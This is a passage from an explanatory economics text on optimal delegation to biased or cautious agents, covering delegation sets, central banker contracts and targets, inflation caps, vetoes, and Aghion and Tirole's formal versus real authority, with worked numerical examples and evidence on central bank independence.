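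*Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) restates the general result, which Melumad and Shibano published in 1991. With squared losses and equally likely states, limiting the agent to two extreme options is best if the principal's ideal action changes with the state more than twice as fast as the agent's, and the principal wants less than the agent in the lowest state and more in the highest. When it changes exactly twice as fast, the timid engineer does equally well with complete freedom and with the two options.

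Amador and colleagues also give conditions for more complicated delegation sets. In one of their examples, the agent wants to adjust the action gradually, but the principal wants it at 0 in the lowest states and at 1 in the highest. The principal's ideal rises from 0 to 1 only across the middle quarter of states. The best delegation set then forbids only the actions between about 0.07 and 0.93. If this pattern repeats over a longer range, the best set has a gap in each repetition. Their conditions cover some cases in which the principal cares more about mistakes in some states than in others.

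Simple limits still suit many practical problems. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) gives conditions under which a trade agreement should set maximum tariffs and leave each government free below them. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) extends the idea to an agent who negotiates with someone else, such as a division that buys goods for an organisation from a supplier whose costs are private. The division knows how useful the goods are but is too willing to spend, so its bias is the opposite of the engineer's. The organisation should let the division offer the supplier any set of prices and quantities, as long as expected spending stays below a cap. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, a maximum price for each quantity is enough.

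### Several decisions at once

A principal that delegates several decisions can restrict them together. Suppose the engineer manages ten similar reservoirs whose right levels are independent of one another, and he has the same bias at each. The council could require the levels he chooses to average 0.5. He would still like every level to be lower, but lowering one now means raising another, so he can only decide where the water is needed most. Whatever his bias, he sets each level at

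*t* + (0.5 − average *t*),

where the average is taken over all the reservoirs. (A few levels may fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.) The council's average loss per reservoir is 1/(12*n*) for *n* reservoirs, or 0.008 for ten, compared with 0.029 if it sets a separate floor of 0.2 for each. With only two reservoirs, the separate floors are better, because the average right level is then often far from 0.5.

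The council can use this rule without knowing how cautious the engineer is, but the rule depends on his bias being the same at every reservoir. A timid engineer who responds too little to circumstances would still keep the levels too close together, and the required average would not correct this.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) describes results by Alexander Frankel for independent decisions with a constant bias and squared losses. Frankel found that a limit on a combination of the actions is best if the states follow the same normal distribution. Even without that distribution, the principal's payoff under such a limit approaches the best possible one as the number of decisions grows. Kleiner adds a test of whether a given arrangement is best, which applies even when there are only a few decisions. A set of separate ranges, one for each decision, can fail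 this test even if each range would be best on its own.

Delegating one decision can also improve the advice a principal gets about another. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, considers a principal who hands over one of two related activities. If the activities are complementary, so that doing more of one makes the other more valuable, the agent may give better advice about the activity the principal still controls, and this can be worth more than the control given up. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes the advice worse, and the principal should keep control of both.

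## Targets, contracts, caps and vetoes compared with a cautious agent

In the running example, the best cautious banker reduces society's expected loss from 4 to 3.47, but the ideal rule would reduce it to 3. The banker does worse than the rule because putting more weight on inflation also weakens the response to shocks. In the 1990s economists proposed ways to lower average inflation without weakening that response.

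### Moving the target or charging for inflation

Suppose the government appoints a banker who weighs output against inflation exactly as society does, but sets an inflation target 1 point below the best rate. The best rate is zero, so the target is −1 and the banker minimises

(*y* − 1)² + (*p* + 1)².

Once people have formed their expectations, the banker's best choice is to set inflation at (*pᵉ* − *e*)/2. Expectations are correct on average only if people expect zero inflation, so the banker sets inflation at −*e*/2. This is the ideal rule, and society's loss is 3. Svensson derived the general version, in which the target equals the socially best inflation rate minus the inflation bias.

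The government could instead leave the target at zero and charge the banker 2 for each point of inflation, measured in the same units as the loss. The banker then minimises

(*y* − 1)² + *p*² + 2*p*.

Because (*p* + 1)² equals *p*² + 2*p* + 1, this differs from the loss under the lower target only by a constant, so the banker makes the same choices. The banker pays 2 after a shock of −2, when inflation is 1, and receives 2 after a shock of +2, when prices fall by 1. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that this kind of contract is best in the standard one-period model. It removes the inflation bias and keeps the best response to shocks, even if the bank has private information.

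Either arrangement still produces a cautious agent. Once wages are set, this banker chooses half a point less inflation than society would like, whatever the shock. The banker is like the host who always stopped one glass short, while Rogoff's banker is like the host who gave the after-effects extra weight. The benefit still comes from caution, but a constant pull toward lower inflation works better than a heavier weight on inflation. The government can also create this caution in someone with ordinary goals, so it doesn't have to find a person with unusual ones.

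The government still has to leave the arrangement alone, so McCallum's objection applies here too. In the running example, it would gain 0.5 by overruling this banker in any year, however large the shock.

A target below the best rate is awkward because inflation would exceed it on average. If the best rate were 2 percent and the bias 1 point, the government would announce a target of 1 percent and inflation would average 2 percent. Svensson accepts that this may happen and that people may not fully believe such targets, but he thinks they are much easier to introduce than contracts.

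A charge has an advantage over a target when people don't know the banker's weight on inflation. In the running example, a charge of 2 removes the bias whatever the weight *w*, but the target needed to remove it is −1/*w*, which depends on the weight. Suppose again that the banker is equally likely to have a weight of 1 or 3. The best single target is −0.6. Inflation then averages 0.2 if the weight is 1 and −0.2 if it is 3, and society's expected loss is 3.33. With the charge, inflation averages zero in both cases, and the expected loss is 3.25. With neither a charge nor a target, the expected loss is 3.69.

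Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, also found that the best contract outperforms the best target in these conditions. Combining the two did best in their model, but would add nothing in this example. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* explains that the contract does better because uncertain preferences make inflation considerably more variable under a target.

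But even with the charge, a banker known to have a weight of 3 offsets only a quarter of each shock, so the loss is 3.5. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, notes that if the bank doesn't share society's preferences, the best contract is no longer a simple function of inflation. Walsh also found that New Zealand's system, with its clear procedures for setting targets and holding the bank accountable, most resembled a performance contract, though it had not yet faced a real test.

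### When extra weight on inflation is still needed

Rogoff's banker becomes useful again if the inflation bias varies from year to year. *Rogoff's "Conservative" Central Banker Restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood, 1997) studies the case in which wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign their contracts.

The problem appears if the running example has a second shock of +1 or −1 that, unlike the original shock, everyone knows before they agree their wages. If this shock is −1, people expect the bank to try to prop up output, so they ask for higher wages. Output still falls by 1, and the bank's attempt to prevent this produces only inflation.

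A constant charge of 2 removes the bias on average, but the known shock still moves inflation up or down. Under this charge, a banker with society's weight produces a loss of 5. A banker with a weight of 1.9 produces a loss of 4.47, because the heavier weight makes this banker react less to the known shock. The ideal rule would ignore the known shock, offset half of the other shock, and produce a loss of 4.

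The government could reach 4 without a conservative banker by varying the charge with the news. It would need a charge of 4 when the known shock is −1 and no charge when it is +1. This fits Herrendorf and Lockwood's finding that extra weight on inflation is desirable only if the government can't fully adjust the banker's instructions to circumstances and can't remove the varying part of the bias in some other way. In their model, the government can use a contract, an inflation target, an employment target or any combination of these.

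Svensson reaches a related result for economies in which a fall in employment tends to last. A constant target removes the average bias but not the part that changes with economic conditions. A target that moves with conditions removes all of the bias but leaves inflation too variable. Giving that moving target to a banker who puts extra weight on inflation achieves the ideal rule.

Extra weight on the inflation target can help even when inflation is too low. *Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* examines an economy in which interest rates sometimes reach zero and can't fall further. Because people anticipate such episodes, inflation tends to stay below target even when interest rates are positive. A "conservative" banker, who cares more about hitting the target, reduces this shortfall and so delivers higher inflation than an ordinary banker.

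### Inflation caps

A government that can't reward or fine its banker can still restrict what the bank may do. Suppose the bank in the running example shares society's goals, but a law forbids inflation above 1. After a bad shock, the bank wants higher inflation but has to stop at 1. After a good shock, it chooses −0.33. Average inflation is 0.33 instead of 1, and society's loss is 3.33, slightly less than under the best cautious banker.

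A law can't specify the right inflation rate for each shock if only the bank can see the shocks, as in Canzoneri's work. The bank could claim every year that conditions justify a stimulus. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, found that society can often do no better than a cap on inflation. They assume that the bank cares only about society's welfare. A government could give Walsh's contract to a bank that also cared about its own pay, but Athey and colleagues observe that governments rarely, if ever, use such contracts.

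In their main example, the bank privately learns how much inflation would be best if output didn't matter. Call this rate *r*. With the running example's other numbers and no supply shock, society's loss is

(*y* − 1)² + (*p* − *r*)²,

and the ideal rule sets inflation at *r*/2. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between −4.5 and 4.5. Their formula then gives a best cap of 1.5, which binds whenever *r* is above 1.5, or in a third of cases. In the other cases the bank chooses freely.

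The cap follows the same principle as the floor in the reservoir example. When the cap binds, *r* averages 3, so the ideal rule would set inflation at 1.5 on average, which equals the cap. Society has to choose the cap before people form their expectations, because once wages are set it would prefer inflation of 2.25 in those cases.

Now suppose *r* varies only between −1 and 1. If people expect zero inflation, the bank wants zero when *r* is −1 and more than zero otherwise, so a cap at zero in effect fixes inflation at zero. Society loses the benefit of the bank's information, but that benefit is smaller than the harm from the temptation to inflate.

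| Arrangement | Society's expected loss, *r* from −4.5 to 4.5 | Society's expected loss, *r* from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 5.38 | 2.17 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 7.75 | 1.33 |
| Best cap | 5.00 | 1.33 |
| Best cautious banker without a cap | 4.95 | 1.28 |
| Ideal rule, or a charge of 2 | 4.38 | 1.17 |

Discretion shrinks gradually between these two cases. If *r* varied between −2 and 2, the best cap would bind about 62 percent of the time. Athey and colleagues prove that, in their main example, the bank should have no discretion once the temptation is at least as large as the strongest reason it could have for low inflation. The bank should also have no discretion in models where surprise inflation does no harm, because it then always wants the highest rate it can set and its choices reveal nothing about the economy.

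The best cautious banker does slightly better than the cap in both columns, though the cap did better in the original example. Which does better depends on how the shocks are distributed, and the differences are small. A cap has the practical advantage that people need to know only the law, not the banker's preferences.

Canzoneri expected the best arrangement to be complicated, perhaps with limits that depended on everything the central bank had reported. Athey and colleagues found that past reports usually shouldn't matter. Punishing a benevolent central bank with worse economic conditions later also hurts society, whereas a company that fines a manager keeps the money.

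This result depends on a technical condition that rules out certain abrupt changes in how likely different states are. An even spread, like the one used here, satisfies the condition. The paper gives examples that violate it, and in those the best arrangement does depend on past reports. The best arrangement may also depend on past reports if the public later receives a reasonably accurate signal of what the bank knew.

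### Minimum savings

A limit can also help a person with present bias. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider someone who must divide his income between now and later. He will learn how badly he needs the money now, but nobody else can check. He will save too little if he stays free to choose, but committing to an exact amount of savings would prevent him from responding to a real need.

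Suppose Ben has an income of 900 and gives future benefits only 80 percent of the weight he thinks they deserve. His satisfaction from spending *c* now and saving *k* is

*n* log *c* + log *k*,

where *n* measures his present need and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. When the money is in his hands, he multiplies the second term by 0.8. In advance, he would plan to save half his income when *n* is 1, and more or less than that as his need varies.

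Ben's best rule is to save at least 400 and decide the rest when the time comes. The rule binds when *n* is above 1, which happens half the time. When his need is greatest, he would have planned to spend 540, but the rule allows only 500. Without a rule he would spend about 587.

The best rule limits Ben's spending even when his need is greatest. Once *n* is above 1.2, he wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need could justify, so letting him spend more as *n* rises would only make the overspending worse. The rule starts to bind earlier, at 1, because slightly below 1.2 the gain from responding to his needs is still too small to make up for his temptation to overspend.

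Anna, who counted future benefits at only half their value, would need a stricter rule. With the same income and needs, she should have to save at least 450. Without a rule she would never save more than that, so the rule would leave her no discretion. Amador and colleagues prove that stronger temptation always raises the required savings and makes the requirement bind more often.

They also prove that the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings whenever needs vary continuously within fixed limits. If greater needs don't become rarer too quickly, this minimum is the only rule needed. Otherwise it may be better to also forbid some intermediate amounts, or even to make some choices wasteful so that they are less tempting.

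Ben could hand his money to a strict friend instead, but the friend wouldn't know how much Ben needed it. A savings floor leaves the decision with Ben, who does know. He can create one himself by putting 400 into an account he can't draw on until later. Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a constitution that caps public spending because every administration values spending more than citizens do.

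### Targets that the bank can change

These limits stay fixed, which makes sense if each year's shock is unrelated to the last. But some changes last for years, and inflation targets have changed in practice. New Zealand's first target range was 0 to 2 percent. It became 0 to 3 percent in 1996 and 1 to 3 percent in 2002. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, announced a task force to reconsider its inflation framework, a review that Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework* calls overdue.

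Clayton and Schaab (2025), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, show that a government can let the central bank choose its own inflation target without returning to discretion, by requiring the bank to set the target one period ahead. The bank faces a penalty for each point of inflation above the target. It can change both the target and the size of the penalty for next year, but this year's are already fixed.

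The delay works because the bank is tempted to create inflation only when people can no longer take it into account. When the bank considers next year's inflation, it still cares how its decision will affect today's expectations, so it is willing to impose the right penalty on itself. Tom was in the same position when he handed over his keys on arriving at the party.

The bank could still misreport what it knows. If it persuaded firms that inflation would be low, they would raise prices less and output would be higher. But next year's target is set to the inflation the government expects given the bank's report, so an understated forecast lowers the target and the bank faces a larger penalty later. In Clayton and Schaab's model, the two incentives cancel exactly, so the bank reports truthfully and the economy reaches the same outcome as under full commitment.

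The right adjustment depends on what has changed. If the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance falls for a long time, central banks reach zero interest rates more often, so the bank should have a higher inflation target and a lighter penalty for exceeding it. If output becomes more sensitive to expected inflation, the temptation to inflate grows, so the target should be lower and the penalty heavier.

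Clayton and Schaab also consider how long the delay should be when firms look several years ahead. In a standard model of price setting, almost all the promises that matter concern the next five years, which happens to match the interval between the Bank of Canada's reviews. As with Walsh's contract, the central bank has to care about the penalty. They suggest that congressional hearings, damage to reputation and the risk of not being reappointed can give it reason to.

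### Deciding compared with blocking

A government might be willing to let a cautious banker block its decisions but not make them. How much protection this veto gives depends on what happens when the banker uses it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies a similar situation, in which officials who want a large budget make a proposal and voters can only accept it or fall back on a default.

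Suppose a typical voter wants the school district to spend 10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the schools get nothing when the proposal fails, the voter will accept anything up to 20 million. If the schools would still get 6 million, the voter will accept at most 14 million. The worse the default is for voters, the more spending officials can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters may therefore be better off if officials can levy some taxes without asking them. In Oregon, districts needed a vote only to spend above a limit, which was based on their 1916 budgets and grew by 6 percent a year.

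Applying this logic to the running example gives a result that is not in their paper. Suppose the government sees the shock and proposes an inflation rate after people have agreed their wages. A banker with a weight of *w* can accept the proposal or refuse it, and if the banker refuses, inflation is zero. As before, *a* is the inflation rate that would bring output up to society's target. The government's ideal rate is *a*/2, and the banker's is *a*/(1 + *w*).

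The banker's loss rises equally on either side of that ideal rate, so the banker accepts any proposal no further from it than zero is. The limit is therefore

2*a*/(1 + *w*).

If *w* is 3 or less, this is at least *a*/2, so the government gets the inflation rate it wants and the veto has no effect. Average inflation is 1 and society's loss is 4, as under discretion. Yet a banker with a weight of 3 who could choose the inflation rate would choose only half the government's rate.

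When a banker with only a veto has a weight *w* above 3, the government proposes the highest rate that the banker will accept. A banker with the power to decide would choose the same rate if its weight were (*w* − 1)/2. The best weight for a banker who decides is about 1.9, so a banker with only a veto needs a weight of about 4.8 to produce the same loss of 3.47. A principal that gives a cautious agent only a veto should choose a much more cautious agent than it would choose to make the decision.

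This rule holds for shocks of any size, but only if the default is zero. The table shows the effect of changing the default when the blocker's weight is 4.8.

| Inflation if the banker refuses | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

With a default of −1 or 2, the banker dislikes the default so much that the government gets whatever inflation it wants. A default of 1 works best of the four because it acts like the inflation cap. After a bad shock, the banker refuses anything above 1, and after a good shock, the government can still lower inflation as it likes. Any blocker with a weight above about 2.3 gives this result, including one who cares only about inflation. So with a well-chosen default, the government doesn't need to know precisely how cautious a blocker is before appointing one.

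Mistakes about the banker do more harm when the default is zero. Suppose people expect inflation of 0.53, the shock is −2 and the banker's weight is 4.8. The most the banker will accept is 1.22. If the government thinks the weight is 4, it will propose 1.41 and the banker will refuse. Inflation is then zero in a year when society needed some, and the loss is 12.4 instead of 6.8. Allowing a second proposal would avoid most of this harm, but the banker might then refuse the first offer in the hope of a lower one.

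## Formal authority, real authority and the agent's effort

The reservoir engineer already knew the right water level, and the central banker could see each shock. Often, though, nobody knows the right decision until someone investigates. Aghion and Tirole study this case, in which the fear of being overruled can discourage the agent from investigating.

### Who decides and who knows

Suppose Clara owns a restaurant and wants to add a dish to the menu. She can research the market, and her chef, Marco, can test recipes. Some dishes would lose money and others would be miserable to cook, but they all look alike until someone investigates, so neither Clara nor Marco would choose one at random. If neither learns anything, the menu stays as it is and both get a payoff of zero.

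Clara's favourite dish would earn her *B*, and Marco's favourite would give him satisfaction worth *b*. Clara gets *αB* on average if the restaurant serves Marco's favourite, and Marco gets *βb* on average if it serves hers. Aghion and Tirole call *α* and *β* the congruence parameters. Both lie between 0 and 1, and they can differ, for example if Marco's favourite sells almost as well as Clara's but hers is tedious to cook. Marco learns how good every dish is with probability *e*, and Clara does with probability *E*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. Marco's wage is fixed, so only the choice of dish motivates him.

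If Clara has formal authority and knows the dishes, she picks her own favourite whatever Marco proposes. If she has learned nothing, she approves his proposal, because it is worth *αB* to her on average and a dish she picked blindly would probably be worse. Marco then has real authority without the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole see this throughout companies, where shareholders have limited control over directors, directors may follow the top executives, and top executives often approve whatever the divisions suggest. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that propose the options while managers keep the formal right to approve them.

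An uninformed principal can still benefit from formal authority if she can check what the agent tells her. Suppose one of the dishes Marco might propose would lose Clara money. She can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't that dish. If she can't check his claim, she can only approve the proposal or do nothing.

### Why an agent works harder if nobody can overrule him

The table shows what each of them expects to get, before subtracting the cost of their own effort.

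| Who has formal authority | Clara's payoff | Marco's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* | *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* |
| Marco | *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*Eβb* |

When Marco has the authority but has learned nothing, he accepts Clara's suggestion if she has one, since *βb* is better than nothing.

Each of them works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gained. If *g*ₚ′ and *g*ₐ′ are the marginal costs of effort for the principal and the agent, the conditions are:

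| Who has formal authority | Clara's effort | Marco's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | (1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*ₚ′(*E*) | (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*) |
| Marco | (1 − *e*)*B* = *g*ₚ′(*E*) | (1 − *βE*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*) |

If Clara decides, Marco's research matters only when she hasn't found her own favourite, so his reward for success is multiplied by 1 − *E*. If he decides, success always gets him his favourite dish, and he gives up only the chance of falling back on hers. Because *β* is below 1, he has a stronger reason to work than when Clara decides. Clara also does less research once she can't impose the result, which encourages him further.

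This reverses the usual effect of supervision. A company that checks its accounts more carefully will have less embezzlement, because everyone knows in advance what counts as embezzling. But Marco's job is to find out which dish is good, and the more Clara investigates, the less his own work affects the outcome.

Now suppose that Clara is informed with a fixed probability of 0.5, perhaps from past experience. Both prizes are 1, *β* is 0.5, and effort costs Marco *e*²/2, so his marginal cost is *e*. He succeeds with probability 0.5 if Clara keeps the authority and 0.75 if she gives it to him. Her payoff is 0.5 + 0.25*α* if she keeps it and 0.125 + 0.75*α* if she delegates. The two payoffs are equal when *α* is 0.75.

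| Arrangement | Clara's payoff, *α* = 0.9 | Clara's payoff, *α* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara keeps authority | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Marco decides but works no harder | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Marco decides and works harder | 0.80 | 0.575 |

The middle row shows only what Clara loses by giving up control, which is that Marco now gets his way when they both know the dishes and disagree. Delegation can benefit her only because he also works harder, and his extra work is worth much more to her when his favourite suits her. Each additional success gives her *α* instead of the 0.5 she would expect from her own research. If *α* were below 0.5, she would prefer him to learn nothing.

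### Why caution does not help here

Suppose Marco is cautious and worries about food poisoning more than Clara does, so his favourite dish contains no shellfish and earns her only 0.9. A bolder chef might prefer a dish that waiters set on fire at the table, which also earns her 0.9. If both chefs like Clara's favourite equally, delegating to either gives her 0.80. Workers asked for smaller wage increases because they expected a cautious central banker, but nobody here responds to Marco's caution, so it only moves his choice away from hers. With *β* still at 0.5, a chef whose favourite was also the most profitable dish would give her 0.875.

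But a principal can gain when the agent dislikes her choices. If Marco shared Clara's goals completely, both congruence parameters would be 1 and she would get 0.75 under either arrangement. She gets 0.80 when he dislikes her favourite dish, because he then leaves less of the research to her. Clara gains because Marco wants his own way, so she would gain from a bold chef too. The gain also requires Marco's favourite dish to suit Clara fairly well.

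If *α* and *β* are equal in this example, so that disagreement hurts both sides equally, delegating is never better than keeping authority, and Clara does best with a chef who shares her goals. Aghion and Tirole's simplest case is symmetrical in this way, with congruence equal to the probability that both prefer the same project. On these numbers, delegating can therefore be better only if the agent loses a lot when the principal chooses and she loses little when he does.

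### An agent with a safe option

Authority can make an agent work less, a possibility Aghion and Tirole address in a footnote. Suppose Marco already knows how to make a plain roast chicken, which would give him 0.8 without any research but lose Clara 0.2. If Clara has authority, she refuses the chicken, and Marco's research still succeeds with probability 0.5. If Marco has authority, he serves the chicken whenever his research fails. Research can then raise his payoff only from 0.8 to 1, so he does less of it. It succeeds with probability 0.2, and Clara's payoff falls to 0.02. In general, when Marco has authority, his research succeeds with probability 1 minus the value he puts on the safe dish, so he works less than he would as a subordinate once that value exceeds 0.5.

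Aghion and Tirole give two remedies. If both sides know about the harmful project in advance, the principal should exclude it when she hands over the decision. With the chicken excluded, Clara gets 0.80 again. If both sides learn the project's payoffs only later, the contract can give the principal a veto in specified circumstances.

Refusing is often the safe option for a cautious agent. An agent who mainly wants to avoid harm may be content if nothing happens, and refusing takes no research. Suppose leaving the menu alone is worth 0.8 to Marco and nothing to Clara. If he has full authority, he again succeeds with probability 0.2, and she gets 0.18. Forbidding him to refuse would not work, because the menu should stay as it is when neither of them knows anything.

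*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) describes a remedy for this problem in a version of the model where the status quo has value. The agent chooses the project, but the principal may rule out the status quo. When only Clara knows the dishes, she forbids the old menu and suggests her favourite, and Marco accepts because any other dish would probably be worse. When he knows the dishes, he still picks his own favourite. When neither knows, she allows the old menu. With the numbers above, Marco's chance of success rises to 0.35 and Clara gets 0.64. Keeping full authority would give her only 0.545, because Marco is happy with the old menu and would do little research under her authority either.

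A principal may want to restrict the agent's choices even if the two agree about everything. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that banning or penalising intermediate actions, which suit someone who knows little, can make the agent gather more information.

Such a ban does less harm if the agent is slightly biased, which is one reason why Ball and Gao find that a small bias can be better than none. In the reservoir example, the engineer may have to study the snow to learn the right level. If he doesn't, the council's best guess is 0.5, and an engineer who shares its goals would choose the same. Banning levels between 0.4 and 0.6 would make him worse off if he didn't study, but it would also force a worse guess on the council. A cautious engineer with a bias of 0.1 would choose 0.4 if he knew nothing. If the council bans everything between 0.3 and 0.5,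 he will be just as willing to set 0.5 as 0.3. He is then worse off if he doesn't study, but the council still gets its best guess. The ban does some harm if he studies the snow and finds that a forbidden level is right. An engineer biased towards high levels would be equally useful, so here too the benefit doesn't depend on caution.

### Reversing the agent's decision

Suppose Clara tells Marco that the choice is his but overrules him whenever she knows the dishes and disagrees. If he doesn't expect this, he has already worked as hard as an independent chef, and with *α* at 0.9 her payoff is 0.84. Once he expects it, he works as little as before and she gets 0.725. Clara, like the central bank, gains from breaking her promise once, but the promise is useful only if people believe it.

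Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that this problem affects every organisation, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. On their view, formal authority exists only at the top, and a boss can delegate only informally, through promises that both sides find worth keeping. Clara would gain 0.1 by overruling Marco today. If he then never trusted her again, she would lose 0.075 in each later period. She therefore keeps her promise not to overrule him if she gives each period at least 57 percent as much weight as the one before.

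Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior with many subordinates could build a reputation for overruling them only when a proposal would lose her money. She would accept their other proposals, even when she knew of something better.

Even without a reputation, a principal can be just as selective about intervening if reversing the agent's decision is difficult or expensive. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start a project without approval, and the principal can stop it later, but only with great difficulty or expense. They compare stopping it to impeaching a president or taking over a company to remove its managers. The principal then steps in only when she has a lot to lose by letting the project continue.

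Suppose Marco's favourite earns Clara 0.9 nine times out of ten but loses her 1.1 the rest of the time, so *α* is 0.7 on average. She can tell whether it will earn or lose only if she has done her own research. Changing the menu after Marco has chosen costs her 0.5.

| Reversing Marco's choice | Marco's chance of success | Clara's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Costs 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
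| Impossible | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With the cost in place, Clara reverses only the harmful dishes. These are rare, so the threat of reversal hardly discourages Marco. A moderate cost could also be best in Lohmann's model of central banking, but there it helped by keeping wage demands low rather than by preserving the agent's effort.

### Keeping the authority but using it less

A principal can encourage an agent without giving up formal authority by having little time to interfere. Suppose Clara opens more restaurants, so her chance of knowing the dishes at Marco's falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and his chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When *α* is 0.9, her payoff from this restaurant rises from 0.725 to 0.776, before counting the time she saves. When *α* is 0.6, it falls from 0.65 to 0.584, because she now approves too many dishes that suit him and not her.

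Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always take on more subordinates than its head can comfortably supervise. Spreading her attention more thinly makes the existing subordinates work harder, which justifies the last hire even though that person would not be worth the extra attention if everyone's behaviour stayed the same. They note that she could not get the same effect by promising to supervise less, since nothing would stop her from breaking the promise.

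Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, the principal doesn't have time for a long investigation, so she is more likely to approve what the agent proposes. Bonuses also increase an agent's real authority, because an agent who shares in the profit looks harder for good projects, and the principal has less reason to check them. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric in the 1980s ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, while its head office was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure.

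### Why an independent agent may share more

The agent may already know something that would help the principal investigate. Suppose Marco knows which dishes are worth considering, and telling Clara would raise her chance of being informed from 0.5 to 0.6. If he has the authority, he can only gain by telling her, because he uses her suggestion only when he has nothing better. If she has the authority, telling her lets her overrule him more often, so he gains only if *β* is greater than his own chance of success.

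When *β* is 0.3, telling Clara raises Marco's payoff by 0.005 if he is independent but lowers it by 0.015 if he is a subordinate, so as a subordinate he keeps quiet. The engineer who only gave advice distorted his information for a similar reason.

Aghion and Tirole add that the comparison can reverse if passing on information takes effort and the two sides' goals are close. An independent agent who almost always finds his favourite option won't bother to share what he knows, while a subordinate gains by keeping a boss he trusts well informed. They also suspect that an independent agent who cared about money might hide that he and the principal wanted the same thing, so he could demand payment for agreeing.

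### When the principal should keep the decision

If authority doesn't affect how hard the agent works, the principal should keep it, at least for the sake of good decisions. In the example, delegating without extra effort lowers Clara's payoff unless *α* is 1. How much people's effort depends on having authority is a question for experiments.

She also has more reason to keep the decision if she already knows a lot. With the same effort costs and prizes, delegating pays only if *α* is above

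(1 − *βE*)/(2 − *β* − *E*).

With *β* at 0.5, this threshold is 0.69 if she is informed 20 percent of the time, 0.75 at 50 percent and 0.86 at 80 percent. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect companies to keep control of the activities they know best and to delegate more innovative ones. *β* and *E* enter the formula in the same way, so the threshold also rises when the agent is happier with the principal's choices. Compared with an agent who likes her choices less, he has less to fear from her authority and would work less hard without it.

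Authority can also be part of an agent's reward. In the example, Marco's payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.531 when he gets to decide, so he might accept a lower wage or give up control of something else. If effort doesn't depend on who decides, Clara should give him the decisions that matter most to him relative to how much they matter to her. Aghion and Tirole think this fits what companies do. Companies often let divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing, but have traditionally kept advertising and union negotiations at head office because these affect the rest of the firm.

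Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2023) model an expert who learns gradually and a principal who can stop the research at any time and decide for herself. This right to interrupt helps the principal when her preferences are far enough from the expert's, but it may hurt her when they are close.

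## Evidence from central banks and laboratory experiments

Most of the evidence on delegating to a cautious agent comes from central banks, because many governments have delegated monetary policy and inflation is easy to measure. Around 1990, economists began scoring central bank laws by how much independence they granted and comparing the scores with inflation.

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. They found no clear relationship between independence and the level or variability of growth or unemployment. This is evidence against Rogoff's theory, in which a cautious banker makes output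 less stable. But with only 16 countries, each hit by different shocks, such an effect would be easy to miss.

These scores measure how hard a central bank is to override, not how cautious it is. An independent banker who shared society's goals would still produce the inflation bias. If independence lowers inflation, independent bankers must also be more cautious than their governments, more patient, or less interested in pushing output above normal. The cross-country studies can't show which of these differences is responsible.

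In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries, using features of the law such as the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Among developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Frequent changes may mean that governments were dismissing governors regardless of the law, although high inflation can also lead to a governor's removal.

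Adam Posen objected in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that central bank independence and low inflation might have a common cause. He argued that where groups that dislike inflation, above all the financial sector, are politically strong, they get both. Once he accounted for this opposition, independence explained little. On this view, a government that copied Germany's law without Germany's politics would gain nothing. Posen also found that countries with independent central banks lost no less output than other countries when they reduced inflation. They should have lost less if people believed those banks and moderated their wage claims in advance.

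Reforms with known dates help with this objection, because researchers can compare the same country before and after its law changed. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues made this comparison in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008) and found that reforms lowered inflation most in countries with moderate limits on politicians' power. Reforms did little where those limits were weak, presumably because politicians could ignore the new law, or where they were already strong, presumably because policy there was less distorted. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez followed 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law granted more independence. However, governments choose when to reform, and one that has decided to fight inflation may change the law and tighten its budget in the same year.

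### What people expect when a cautious banker leaves

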